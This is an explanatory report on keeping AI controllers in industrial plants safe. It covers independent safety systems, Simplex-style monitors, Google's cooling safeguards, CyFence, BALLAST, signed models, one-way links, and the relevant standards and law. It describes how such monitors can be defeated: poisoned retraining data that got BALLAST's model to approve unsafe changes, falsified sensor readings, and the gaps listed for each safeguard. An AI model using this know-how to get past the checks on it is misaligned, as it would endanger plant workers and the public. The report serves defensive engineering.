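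Forty-eight hours would be enough for every outage in the table of 2026 failures, the longest of which lasted 22 hours, but not for the suspension of Fable 5, or for the Israeli food producer whose engineers needed most of a week to rebuild a refrigeration controller. In SANS Institute's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), 22% of organisations reported an incident in the past year, and nearly a fifth of the incidents took over a month to put right. The survey had about 330 respondents, so that fifth represents only about 15 organisations. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms* reports that half of all the incidents began with unauthorised access from outside, often through the remote maintenance connection of a supplier or other third party.

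The 15% also overstates the danger of losing only an AI controller, because most plants would go back to conventional automation, not hand operation. The exceptions are likely to be the processes that plants bought AI to control. At Yokkaichi, going back to the DCS would mean adjusting the valves by hand about 192 times in 48 hours. The AI has been doing that work since 2022, so the newest operators may never have done it.

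## Designs that keep a plant safe when the AI or a supplier fails

An operator can switch off a failing AI controller only after noticing a problem, and by then a tank may already be full. Designers therefore add equipment that automatically forces the plant into a safe state, replaces the AI's commands, or prevents a bad model or connection from controlling the valves. None of these designs protects against every kind of failure.

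### Independent safety systems

The switch that cuts off the tank's inflow at 90% is a small safety system with a level sensor, logic that compares the reading with 90%, and an actuator that closes the inflow. The ordinary controller has the same three kinds of part, and the switch protects the tank from controller failures only if the two systems share no parts.

If the control and protection systems share a sensor, one false reading gives both the wrong information. If they share a computer, anyone who takes it over can change both, as the attackers did at the Israeli refrigeration plant. If they share a valve and it jams open, neither can close it. Shared tools are also a risk. Triton reached a separate safety system through the workstation that engineers used to program it.

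Some invented numbers show how much sharing costs. Suppose the controller drives the tank towards overflow once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that one in ten of the controller's failures has a cause that also disables the safety system. The yearly rate becomes

*0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.011*

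or one overflow in about 92 years. Even that is optimistic if someone is attacking the plant, because an attacker will look for the shared part.

The same arithmetic applies when an AI controller saves energy by running closer to a limit. If the plant then needs its safety system once a year instead of once in ten years, it will overflow ten times as often, even though the safety system itself has not changed.

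Mechanical devices, like the relief valves that still worked at the refrigeration plant, are the hardest to attack because they have no program. Some manufacturers fit programmable devices with a physical key switch that blocks reprogramming, but it helps only if staff leave it locked.

A safety system responds only to limits that somebody chose in advance. The 90% switch won't react if the controller spoils the product or wears out a pump while the level is at 60%. Safety systems also act late, usually by stopping the process, so another layer that steps in earlier may be worth adding.

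### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance puts a simple, verified monitor between a complex controller and the plant. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on running equipment. It works in five steps:

1. The untrusted controller (here, the AI) reads the sensors and proposes a command.
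2. The monitor calculates what state the plant would reach if it carried out the command.
3. If that state lies within a boundary fixed in advance, the command goes to the actuator.
4. If it lies outside, the monitor discards the command and hands control to a verified backup, typically a PID loop that engineers have analysed thoroughly.
5. The AI regains control only when the plant is well inside the boundary again, and preferably after someone has found out why it left.

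This design is attractive because it requires no proofs about the AI, and proofs about large neural networks are rarely possible. The proofs cover only the monitor, the backup and the boundary.

The boundary has to be stricter than the limit it protects, because the plant keeps moving while the monitor and the backup do their work. For the tank, the highest safe switching level is

*h = h_max − r(T + d) − ε*

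where *h_max* is the level the tank must not exceed, *r* the fastest rate at which it can fill, *T* the time between checks, *d* the delay before the backup takes effect, and *ε* the sensor's error. Say the tank fills at up to 3 points a minute, the monitor checks once a minute, the drain takes two minutes to open, and the sensor is accurate to one point. To stay below 90%, the monitor has to switch at 90 − 9 − 1 = 80%.

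| Situation | Fill rate (points a minute) | Time between checks | Delay | Switching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank with a monitor on site | 3 | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 80% |
| Same tank, checked every five minutes | 3 | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 68% |
| Small vessel, same equipment | 30 | 1 minute | 2 minutes | None |
| Small vessel, fast equipment | 30 | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 83% |

In the second row, a monitor that checks every five minutes leaves the AI only eight percentage points of room above its 60% setpoint. In the third row, the formula gives −1%, so no boundary works and the plant needs a faster monitor and valve.

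The backup must also be strong enough. If the drain can remove at most 5 points a minute and the inflow can reach 6, opening the drain does not stop the rise, so the backup has to cut the inflow as well.

When several quantities interact, engineers define the boundary with a function that measures how far the plant is from its setpoint. Let *x* be the deviation from the setpoint and let the backup choose the command *u = Fx*. Engineers look for a matrix *P* such that

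*V(x) = xᵀPx*

is positive for every deviation and shrinks at every step while the backup is in control. They then pick the largest *c* for which every state with *V(x) ≤ c* respects the limits of both the plant and its actuators. With the linear model used earlier, the monitor accepts the AI's command only if *V(Ax + Bu) ≤ c*. If the command fails that test, the backup takes over from a state that is still inside the boundary and keeps it there, because *V* can only shrink. A real design subtracts a margin for disturbances and errors in the model. In a vessel whose contents go on heating up after the heater stops, such a boundary depends on both the temperature and how fast it is rising.

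A sensor that gives false readings defeats the monitor, as it would a safety switch that relied on it, so the monitor needs its own sensor. The monitor also cannot check a false command that enters between it and the valve.

### Google's cooling system

The best-known AI controller with a local check on its commands cools Google's data centres. At first it only made recommendations, and staff decided which to carry out. DeepMind (2016), an AI company owned by Google, tested the model on a live data centre and reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. But staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

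By August 2018 the system was controlling the equipment directly in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program then picks the action that should use the least energy within the safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks the action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

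That check is one of eight safeguards they list. The right-hand column gives a failure that each could still miss.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Discard actions with low confidence | A confident mistake |
| Two checks of each action, in the cloud and on site | Keep actions within the operators' limits | A harmful action within the limits |
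| Continuous monitoring | Detect breaches of the safety limits | False sensor readings |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | Remove the AI after a breach | Damage done before the switch |
| Smooth transfer | Avoid sudden changes during a switch | A fault that needs a sudden change |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | Keep the two in contact | A long outage, which the backup has to cover |
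| Conventional rules as backup | Keep the cooling running without the AI | A fault in sensors or equipment that both use |
| Human override | Let staff take over at any time | Staff who are looking at false data |

The design resembles Simplex, with the on-site limits as the monitor and the conventional rules as the backup. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. Savings relative to past performance rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable, but they don't report how often it fell back to the conventional rules, and they report no tests against an attacker.

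*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system in more detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested it at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI used 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings.

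A program can guarantee a limit on an action, because it can check the command before sending it. Whether a temperature will stay in range later on is a prediction. Luo's group therefore trained several neural networks and rejected an action unless

*μ + ασ ≤ u*

where *μ* is the networks' average prediction, *σ* measures how much they disagree, *α* sets the caution and *u* is the limit. This helps in unfamiliar conditions, where the networks tend to disagree. It would do less against a biased sensor, because all the networks learned from the same readings and could agree on the same mistake. Both the AI and the conventional rules sometimes broke the limits on readings, partly because people had set some of them too tightly. At times the 59 limits on actions contradicted one another and ruled out every possible action, so a design has to say what happens when the AI has no permitted move.

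The trials also gave the fallback unusually thorough practice, because the AI and the rule-based fallback controlled the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover from their comparison because the previous controller's effects lingered. A fallback can therefore take control within seconds but still need hours to undo what the AI did.

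It is unclear whether Google still runs the 2018 system. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense and credits it with a 40% saving across Google's data centres, but that figure comes from the advisory version. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still cites the 2016 result, and warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. It is also disputed whether the system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count it until a public first-hand source confirms it, while Luo's group call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to it. An on-site limit works the same way whether or not the system uses reinforcement learning.

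### Signed models and attested computers

On-site limits treat every model as suspect. Signatures and attestation try to keep the wrong model from running at all.

To sign a model file, the supplier calculates the file's fingerprint and combines it with a secret key. The plant checks the result with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one weight. A valid signature proves where a file came from, but the file may still be unsafe, as the SolarWinds updates were. An old version with a known fault also keeps its valid signature.

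After acceptance testing, an operator can add its own signature to the model file and set the computer that loads the model to refuse any file without both signatures. The second signature records that the plant approved that version. This is difficult when models change often. Luo's group retrained daily, which is too often for each version to get a six-month review like Yokkaichi's.

Automated tests could fill part of the gap if they check how a model's predictions change when the commands change. Luo and colleagues found that some of their models predicted energy use well even though the predictions did not depend on the commands. The conventional rules had rarely varied their settings, so the old data contained little information about the effect of changing them. The team then wrote tests that changed one setting, such as chilled-water temperature, and compared the predicted effect with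 what engineers expected. A plant could require each new model to pass similar tests before signing it.

The signature check is also only as reliable as the computer that performs it. With hardware attestation, a security chip records the fingerprint of each start-up program before it runs. The chip signs this record together with a fresh random number from the operator, so an intruder cannot reuse an old record. The operator can compare the record with the approved list. Attestation would reveal a replaced operating system or model loader, but it would miss a change made in memory after start-up, which is how fast16 worked. With a hosted model, the operator can use attestation only if the provider offers it.

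### A protected check inside the controller

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory ordinary programs can't read or change. In *CyFence*, Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) use it to protect only a small checker, the controller's inputs and the instructions for recovery. They argue against putting the whole controller there because a large program is hard to verify, especially one based on machine learning, and every update would open a way into the protected area.

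The checker first confirms that each command arrives on time. Then it tests whether the controlled quantity is approaching its setpoint as it should, between the bounds

*setpoint ± e^(−ωξt)*

where *ω* reflects how fast the loop responds and *ξ* how strongly it damps oscillations. The bounds close in on the setpoint as time *t* passes. If the quantity leaves them, a second controller takes over, one with no outside connection for an attacker to use. This is close to Simplex, with the monitor on the same chip as the controller it watches.

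Longari and colleagues tried the design on a car's anti-lock brakes. In simulation, they tampered with the controller's constants, its setpoint and its output. The checker detected the changes in 0.18 to 0.88 seconds, and it detected the largest changes fastest.

| Change to the setpoint | Braking distance without CyFence | Braking distance with CyFence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.87 m | 62.87 m |
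| Small | 63.63 m | 63.56 m |
| Medium | 71.87 m | 64.20 m |
| Large | 90.68 m | 63.87 m |

The large change did less harm than the medium one because the checker caught it sooner. On a real microcontroller, the check added 27 microseconds to a loop that must finish within 5,000. It added 502 microseconds when the chip calculated the bounds instead of looking them up. The researchers call both delays negligible, but the longer one takes 10% of the available time, which a busy controller might not be able to spare.

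No one has reported testing CyFence on a process plant, where slower loops would make its bounds narrow more slowly. If a tank behaved like the brakes but a thousand times more slowly, detection would take between 3 and 15 minutes, which may be acceptable because the tank's level also changes slowly. The formula for the bounds assumes a linear loop with fixed properties, so a learned controller would need different bounds. CyFence can catch a tampered controller, but its checker relies on sensor readings sent over the network, so it would miss false data injected into them.

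### A learned model as gatekeeper

CyFence takes its bounds from an equation, while *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network for this purpose, to make a different defence safe. That defence keeps changing the network addresses of a plant's computers, so an intruder's map of the network soon goes out of date. The changes can delay or lose messages between controllers and equipment. If that happens while a valve is moving, the defence itself may disrupt the process.

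Before each address change, a learned model of the plant forecasts tank levels and acidity. A second program blocks the change if the forecast comes too close to an alarm limit. The results come from 50 simulated half-hour runs of the SWaT water plant. In the table, a violation means a reading stayed outside its alarm limits for two consecutive seconds.

| Defence | Intruder's probes that reached a live address | Lost messages | Violations in 50 runs |
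|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addresses | 99.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Closest earlier method | 12.4% | 5.90% | 5 |
| BALLAST | 14.8% | 0.08% | 0 |

BALLAST hides the plant almost as well as the earlier method and disturbs it far less. But the plant with fixed addresses had no violations either, so the safety result is only that BALLAST itself did little harm. Even for that, the evidence is thin. If the two methods were equally safe, a gap as wide as five runs with violations against none would still arise about 5.6% of the time. Fifty clean runs are also compatible with a violation in up to 5.8% of half-hour runs, which could mean almost three violations a day.

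The blocking step matters, because Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues counted eight violations when they removed it. They have not shown that it needs a neural network. An address change disturbs the computer network for a fraction of a second and a tank takes minutes to respond, so checking whether the current level is near its limit might work as well. They say they still have to make this comparison.

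A learned model of the plant also goes out of date. When the model was wrong about a pump's efficiency by 10%, there was one violation in 50 runs. With several errors combined, there were five, as many as with the earlier method. The system's detection rate for hostile probes fell at the same time from 94% to 78%, so a stale model weakened both safety and security.

Poisoning was worse. Attackers who could falsify up to 10% of the retraining records got the model to approve an unsafe change in 78.5% of trials. Adding a check that uses no machine learning cut this to 12.1%. The check only tests whether the water entering a tank, minus the water leaving, matches the change in level. An intruder could still get past it by falsifying the readings and command records so that they agree, as in a covert attack.

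Every BALLAST run took place in software, although the abstract mentions a testbed. The researchers expect their first results with real PLCs in early 2027, and some commercial network switches may be far too slow for the method. BALLAST also doesn't inspect commands, so an intruder who already controls an engineer's workstation can still open a valve.

### One-way connections

A plant can instead remove the path for incoming commands. A one-way gateway, or data diode, has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, such as a light source and a detector at opposite ends of an optical fibre. Readings can leave the plant, but nothing can return through it, whatever software an attacker controls outside. Because the receiver can't request lost data, the sender has to send data more than once or add extra data for correcting errors.

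A one-way link barely limits a cloud AI that only monitors or forecasts, but it prevents a cloud AI from controlling equipment. Google's cooling system couldn't work across such a link unless someone typed in a new set of actions every five minutes. At the Polish wind and solar farms, one-way links would have blocked the attackers' route, but the grid operator would have permanently given up the remote control that it lost in the attack.

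Running the model on site avoids much of the problem. The plant sends its historical data out through the gateway, the supplier trains a model on it, and the finished model controls the valves from inside the plant, where a cloud outage can't interrupt it. Staff still have to bring in each new model, usually on a portable drive that they have to check because Stuxnet spread on such drives. The supplier can no longer diagnose faults or fix flaws remotely, and the gateway doesn't protect the plant's data after it leaves.

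Where a plant has to accept outside commands, a filter can limit them to a narrow range. If the only outside command the tank accepts is a level setpoint between 55% and 65%, an attacker who has taken over the cloud provider can only hold the level at 65% or move it up and down within that range. That could waste energy and wear out the valve, but it wouldn't overflow the tank. The filter has to sit inside the plant, on a computer that the supplier can't reconfigure.

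### Human approval or automatic fallback

Many engineers would rather have a person approve each of the AI's commands. A person knows things that no sensor reports, such as that a contractor is working on the drain or that the pump sounds wrong. People can also object to a command that breaks no rule. Evonik already has a person approve each command, and Smith and Ingram's advice to limit automation supports this approach.

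Having a person approve every decision is slow. A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and checking them at two minutes each would take 9.6 hours. In Luo's trials, each decision could involve 12 settings. Google's operators asked for automation after doing this work themselves. Anyone who approves hundreds of sound recommendations in a row is also likely to stop reading them closely. Some faults also need a fast response. If the drain shuts while inflow raises the tank level by 3 percentage points a minute, the level goes from 60% to 90% in ten minutes, less time than the Yokkaichi operators used to leave between adjustments.

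False data are a more serious objection to operator approval, because more staff or time would not solve the problem. Suppose a tank is 60% full but its sensor reads 20%, and the AI recommends closing the drain. An operator who sees 20% on the screen will agree, because that would be the right decision for a tank at 20%. Approval protects the plant only if the approver has information that the AI lacks, for example from a separate gauge, a camera or a colleague beside the tank.

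A strange recommendation is also an unreliable sign that the AI is wrong. Google's staff were surprised when the AI made the water colder than usual in winter, but this saved energy. The Yokkaichi operators asked to stop an AI that turned out to be working well. Reviewers would lose much of the AI's benefit if they rejected every unfamiliar recommendation, but they can't check the AI by accepting them all.

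Automatic fallback is fast and isn't subject to fatigue, but it responds only to conditions specified in advance. An attacker can also trigger it by falsifying a sensor reading until the monitor removes the AI from control. If the conventional controller that takes over uses the same sensor, it then acts on the false reading. Frequent false alarms are also harmful because they put staff under pressure to widen the limits.

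Anything that can go wrong within minutes needs an automatic response. People should approve lasting changes, such as a new model version, a wider limit, or the return to AI control after a fallback, because there is time to check a second gauge or call the supplier. Neither a monitor nor a tired reviewer is likely to notice slow damage that happens within the limits. Regular comparison with independent measurements is the best protection against it.

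### When stopping is dangerous

Automatic fallback also needs a safe state to switch to, and shutting everything down is often the wrong choice. Longari and colleagues suggest shutdown as the recovery policy for complex machines such as factory robots. It makes sense there because a robot arm without power is usually harmless.

If all the fans in a negative-pressure laboratory stop, the room's pressure drifts towards the corridor's and air no longer flows reliably inward. The fallback therefore has to keep the extraction running or, if the extraction fails, stop the air supply at once and seal the room.

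Cooling can't simply stop, because a chemical reaction that gives off heat may speed up as it warms, and a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops. The reactor still produces roughly 6% to 7% of its full heat just after the chain reaction stops, and about 0.5% a day later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, the cooling has to remove about 200 megawatts at first and 15 megawatts the next day.

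Designers therefore choose a safe position for each actuator. When a valve loses power or its signal, a spring can open or close it, or it can stay where it was. For the tank, the inflow valve should close. The drain should open only if the tank's contents can be safely released downstream, which may not be possible if they are toxic. Leaving either valve where it was is unsafe if the flows are changing.

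The fallback for a fan or cooling pump has to be a working controller that has its own power supply and sensors and does not need the cloud. It also needs staff who remember how to run it, and the SANS survey suggests that few plants could rely on manual operation for long. Most containment plants could not match the daily controller swaps in Luo's buildings, but they could test the fallback by handing control to it every few weeks, at a quiet time and with the AI ready to resume.

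## What guidance, standards and law require

An operator may install an independent safety switch or insist on a signed model because an agency advises it, a certifier checks for it, or the law requires it. Most provisions specific to AI in industrial plants are still advisory. The binding rules are mostly older and do not mention AI, but some apply to a changed model.

### Advice from nine agencies

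The most detailed advice is the December 2025 guidance from nine agencies, including CISA, in seven countries. Its firmest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Language models can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false answers, which an operator may believe and act on. It is less clear whether the warning covers learned valve controllers. The one at Yokkaichi is not a language model and leaves the interlocks in place, so the warning probably does not rule it out.

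The agencies are more permissive about ordinary control. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They also want operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to conventional automation when the AI's output gets worse. They suggest no figures, and both of their worked examples concern software that predicts maintenance needs. The stated risk in one example is replacing a part too early, which offers little help to an engineer deciding how far an AI may move a drain valve.

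The advice on false sensor data is brief but sound. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can see and hear.

The demands on suppliers are more specific. CISA advises operators to negotiate for:

- a full description of the AI features in a product, with a bill of materials and the place where each model is hosted
- notice if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
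- a policy on how the supplier may use, store and transmit the plant's data
- operation on the plant's premises, or at least without a continuous connection to the supplier's cloud
- conditions for switching AI features off, with the operator in control of the switch

This list does not include advance notice of a new model version. The agencies also tell operators to keep refining models with new data, although every refinement invalidates earlier test results. They say testing should start on equipment built for testing and move to the working plant later.

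All of this is voluntary. The named contributors include BP and five companies that sell network or security products, but none of the large AI developers or cloud providers, which would have to accept many of these terms. A small water utility may ask for an off switch and not get one. It can still decline to buy, and NSA (2025), summarising the guidance, advises integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

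### Zero trust and the management of change

In April 2026, CISA and four other US agencies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which covers operational technology (OT) security in general. Zero trust means that no user or device gets access just because it is already inside the network. The agencies assume that an intruder has already got in and advise on limiting what that intruder can do.

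Several of the agencies' recommendations would make false commands harder to send. Plants can set read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, so an AI station at a column like Yokkaichi's could write to its two valves and nothing else. Suppliers should get remote access only for a stated purpose and a limited time. The agencies also consider signing messages more important than encrypting them, partly because an expired certificate doesn't have to stop the plant if the messages remain readable. Neither signing nor encryption proves that the sensor measured correctly.

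The most useful part for an AI controller is the section on management of change, the formal procedure a plant follows before altering anything that could affect safety. CISA describes a board that reviews the engineering, safety, physical, operational and maintenance effects of each change. A manager then authorises the change in writing, and staff make a full backup immediately before and after it. The agencies admit that this process is almost always slower than patching office software, so they want a faster procedure for flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting.

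This procedure suits AI models well, although it doesn't explicitly cover them, because new weights can change how a valve moves as much as a new control program can.

### Why a learned model fits the safety standards badly

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover safety systems in industry. IEC 61508 is the general one, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Regulators and insurers treat both as good practice, though neither is a law. Independent bodies certify equipment against IEC 61508.

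The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), which depends on how often a function may fail when needed.

| Level | Permitted failures on demand | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence in the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 30,000 |

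The last column is a calculation, not a requirement, and it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real emergencies. The second assumption is harder to justify for a learned model, because the dangerous cases are often ones that nobody thought to simulate.

Testing alone would not be enough, because both standards also require engineers to write down what the safety function must do and trace each requirement through the design and the code to a test. A requirement such as "close the inflow at 90%" can't be traced through a neural network, because no particular weight corresponds to it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This covers only one narrow use, but it is the closest the standard comes to a position on AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how learned components might fit into functional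 safety but contains no requirements that anyone could certify against.

A learned model is much easier to accommodate outside the safety system. IEC 61511 does not let an engineer assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A supplier's claim that its AI has never failed therefore can't justify a weaker safety system. If the AI is likely to cause dangerous failures more often than once in 100,000 hours, the engineer has to use the higher rate.

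IEC 61511 also requires an assessment of how an attacker might compromise the safety system. Protection against false readings and commands again depends on the safety function having its own sensor and valve.

### Security standards and bills of materials

IEC 62443 is the main security standard for industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, each with a target security level, and controls the connections between them. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 4 against well-funded attackers who know industrial systems. Separate parts of the standard cover the plant owner, the companies that install and maintain its systems, and the manufacturers of its components.

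A certificate under IEC 62443 can show that a controller authenticates its users or that a manufacturer follows a secure development process, but not that a model inside the product will choose the right valve opening. The standard's integrity requirements cover data in transit and obviously invalid inputs, so a plausible but false level reading of 20% would pass.

TS 104 223, a baseline for the security of AI itself from the standards body ETSI, began as a UK government code of practice and has since become a European standard. It deals with model changes more directly than any other document discussed here. Developers must treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. They should also help customers evaluate changes, for example by offering previews and interfaces that let a customer stay on a named version. But the baseline applies to all kinds of AI and does not cover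 industrial concerns such as pumps or pressure. CISA lists it among the leading technical standards, but notes that international AI standards are broadly designed for office IT.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, so that a plant can quickly check whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. For AI, the agencies treat the usual minimum contents as the starting point, and a G7 cybersecurity group has discussed additions that would describe the AI itself. The two main SBOM file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already record models and datasets. Getting the information is harder. According to CISA, older OT products rarely have an SBOM, and operators may have to judge the supplier by how it handles known flaws.

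Even a complete list can show which dataset a supplier used but not whether somebody poisoned it. For a hosted model, a list delivered with the contract may be out of date within a day.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or if it falls under a listed use. The listed use for infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants and containment laboratories are not on the list. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the infrastructure category "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions to fall within it.

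The EU changed its definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The provider decides the purpose. The regulation's preamble adds that a system intended solely for automation or for optimising performance has no safety function.

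An AI that controls pumps in a district heating network to save energy has no safety purpose, but its failure might burst a pipe. The operator could argue that the AI's failure endangers nobody because an independent relief valve would prevent a burst. That argument is not conclusive, because a relief valve can also fail. A court is unlikely to settle the question until the duties apply.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are meant to help with such cases, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the guidelines clarify that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends only on the system's intended purpose. A plant operator therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by having someone approve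 each command.

For systems that qualify, the Act requires risk management, logs, human oversight and protection against poisoned data, poisoned models and manipulated inputs. As written, these requirements cover most attacks on an AI controller. But providers in the infrastructure category assess their own compliance, so there is no outside certificate to ask for.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard also notes. The European Parliament and Council say they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. AI in machinery gets its own requirements under machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

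If a system is already on the market before the new requirements start to apply to it, operators can keep using it and suppliers can sell more units without meeting those requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change makes the requirements apply in full. This protects existing plants from sudden costs, but it also gives suppliers a reason not to improve old models.

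### Other European, British and American law

NIS2, an EU directive on the security of essential services, applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk. It covers energy, water, chemicals and several other sectors. Organisations it covers must manage the security of their direct suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A supplier's mistake can count as an incident even if there was no attack.

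The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of connected products, including industrial controllers. Since September 2026 they have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of their other duties begin in December 2027. They will have to keep a bill of materials, but need not give it to customers. Where technically feasible, they must also supply security fixes separately from changes in function. If suppliers of AI controllers follow that rule, a plant could install an urgent fix without also accepting a new model. A hosted service falls under the Act only if it is part of such a product, which may exclude a model that the plant rents directly from the developer. Compliance with the Act can count towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

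The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, it would extend existing security duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, and let regulators designate suppliers as critical. Designation would put some of the duty on a supplier whose failure could stop several plants at once. Incident reports would be due within 24 and 72 hours, as in the EU.

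The United States regulates by sector. Electricity companies must meet security standards known as NERC CIP, which include checks on suppliers, software sources and changes to important systems. Federal security directives cover pipelines. The security programme for high-risk chemical facilities lapsed in July 2023, when Congress did not renew it.

Chemical plants must still follow safety law, which may matter more to an AI controller. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety rule applies to plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, the plant must record the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and must inform and train affected staff. The only exception is a replacement in kind, such as an identical pump. The rule does not mention AI models, but a retrained model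 that moves valves differently probably would not count as a replacement in kind. EU and UK laws on major accident hazards also require plants to control modifications.

### Nuclear plants and containment laboratories

Nuclear regulators control changes most strictly. In the United States, a plant must evaluate a proposed change in writing and get approval first if the change would raise accident risks more than minimally. Licensed sites in the UK must classify modifications by their importance to safety and get the regulator's agreement for the most serious ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also requires US plants to protect their safety-related computers from attack, and recommends that links out of the most critical networks be one-way. Such links would prevent a cloud-hosted model from controlling equipment on those networks.

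In September 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It proposes that rigour should increase with an AI's autonomy and with the severity of the consequences if it fails. An assistant that searches documents would need relatively little, while one that operated containment isolation valves would need the most. The paper is not binding, and the regulators would judge any application under their existing rules.

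The rules for laboratories set required results without specifying the type of controller. The main US biosafety manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, says that air must not flow out of a high-containment laboratory even when equipment fails. It recommends testing such laboratories every year and after significant modifications. The manual is advisory, although funders and regulators often expect laboratories to follow it. US law on the most dangerous microbes requires a biosafety plan and security for the computers that control access to the microbes.

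None of these laboratory rules addresses AI or the pressure-sensor attack that Barua and colleagues tested. But a requirement that airflow never reverse applies whether the cause is a broken fan, a false reading or a new AI model. A laboratory that tested only for broken fans would meet the usual expectation but could miss reversals from the other two causes.

The table compares how the main documents treat each kind of problem.

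| Document | Force | False commands | False sensor data | Model changes | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance | Voluntary | Limits on AI control | Checks against other evidence | Testing, but no notice period | Detailed contract terms |
| Zero-trust guide | Voluntary | Signatures and narrow permissions | Monitoring for abnormal behaviour | Formal review and backups | Limited, supervised access |
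| IEC 61511 | Good practice | Independent safety function | Only with an independent sensor | Review if safety is affected | Competence of those involved |
| IEC 62443 | Certifiable | Authentication and zones | Data in transit | Software, not model behaviour | Separate parts for each role |
| ETSI baseline | Voluntary unless a contract adopts it | Little | Little | New tests and named versions | Security of the supply chain |
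| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 | Human oversight | Manipulated inputs | New assessment after a substantial change | Written agreements |
| OSHA process safety rule | Binding | Safety analysis | Upkeep of sensors and alarms | Review before the change | Duties for contractors on site |

### A model that changes overnight

Suppose a chemical plant uses a hosted model to set the temperature of a reactor's cooling water. The plant holds enough flammable material to fall under the OSHA rule or its European equivalents. At 2 a.m. the developer replaces the model with a new version under the same name. The day shift notices the cooling water is two degrees warmer than usual, and nothing else happens.

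The ETSI baseline expects the supplier to announce such an update in advance, but only a contract would make that binding, so the plant may not have been owed any notice. The plant probably broke its own duty, though, because the process changed before anyone had reviewed the change or informed the staff. Not knowing about the update doesn't excuse the plant, because it chose a supplier that could change the process without asking.

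The operator does not have to report the update to any authority while it causes no harm, except perhaps at a nuclear site, where the change could have needed approval beforehand. If the reactor overheats and production stops, an operator covered by NIS2 would have 24 hours to send its first warning, and might spend much of that time finding out that the model had changed. Most safety law also requires a report if the accident injures anyone or releases a dangerous substance.

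The plant has to retest the model because only the plant can see how the model behaves with its reactor. The developer should repeat its own security tests, but it may never have seen data from such a reactor. If the system were high-risk under the AI Act, its provider would also have to repeat the formal assessment after a substantial modification, unless it had planned and assessed the change in advance. The provider would often be the company that built the cooling product rather than the developer of the underlying model, and that company might also have learned of the update that morning.

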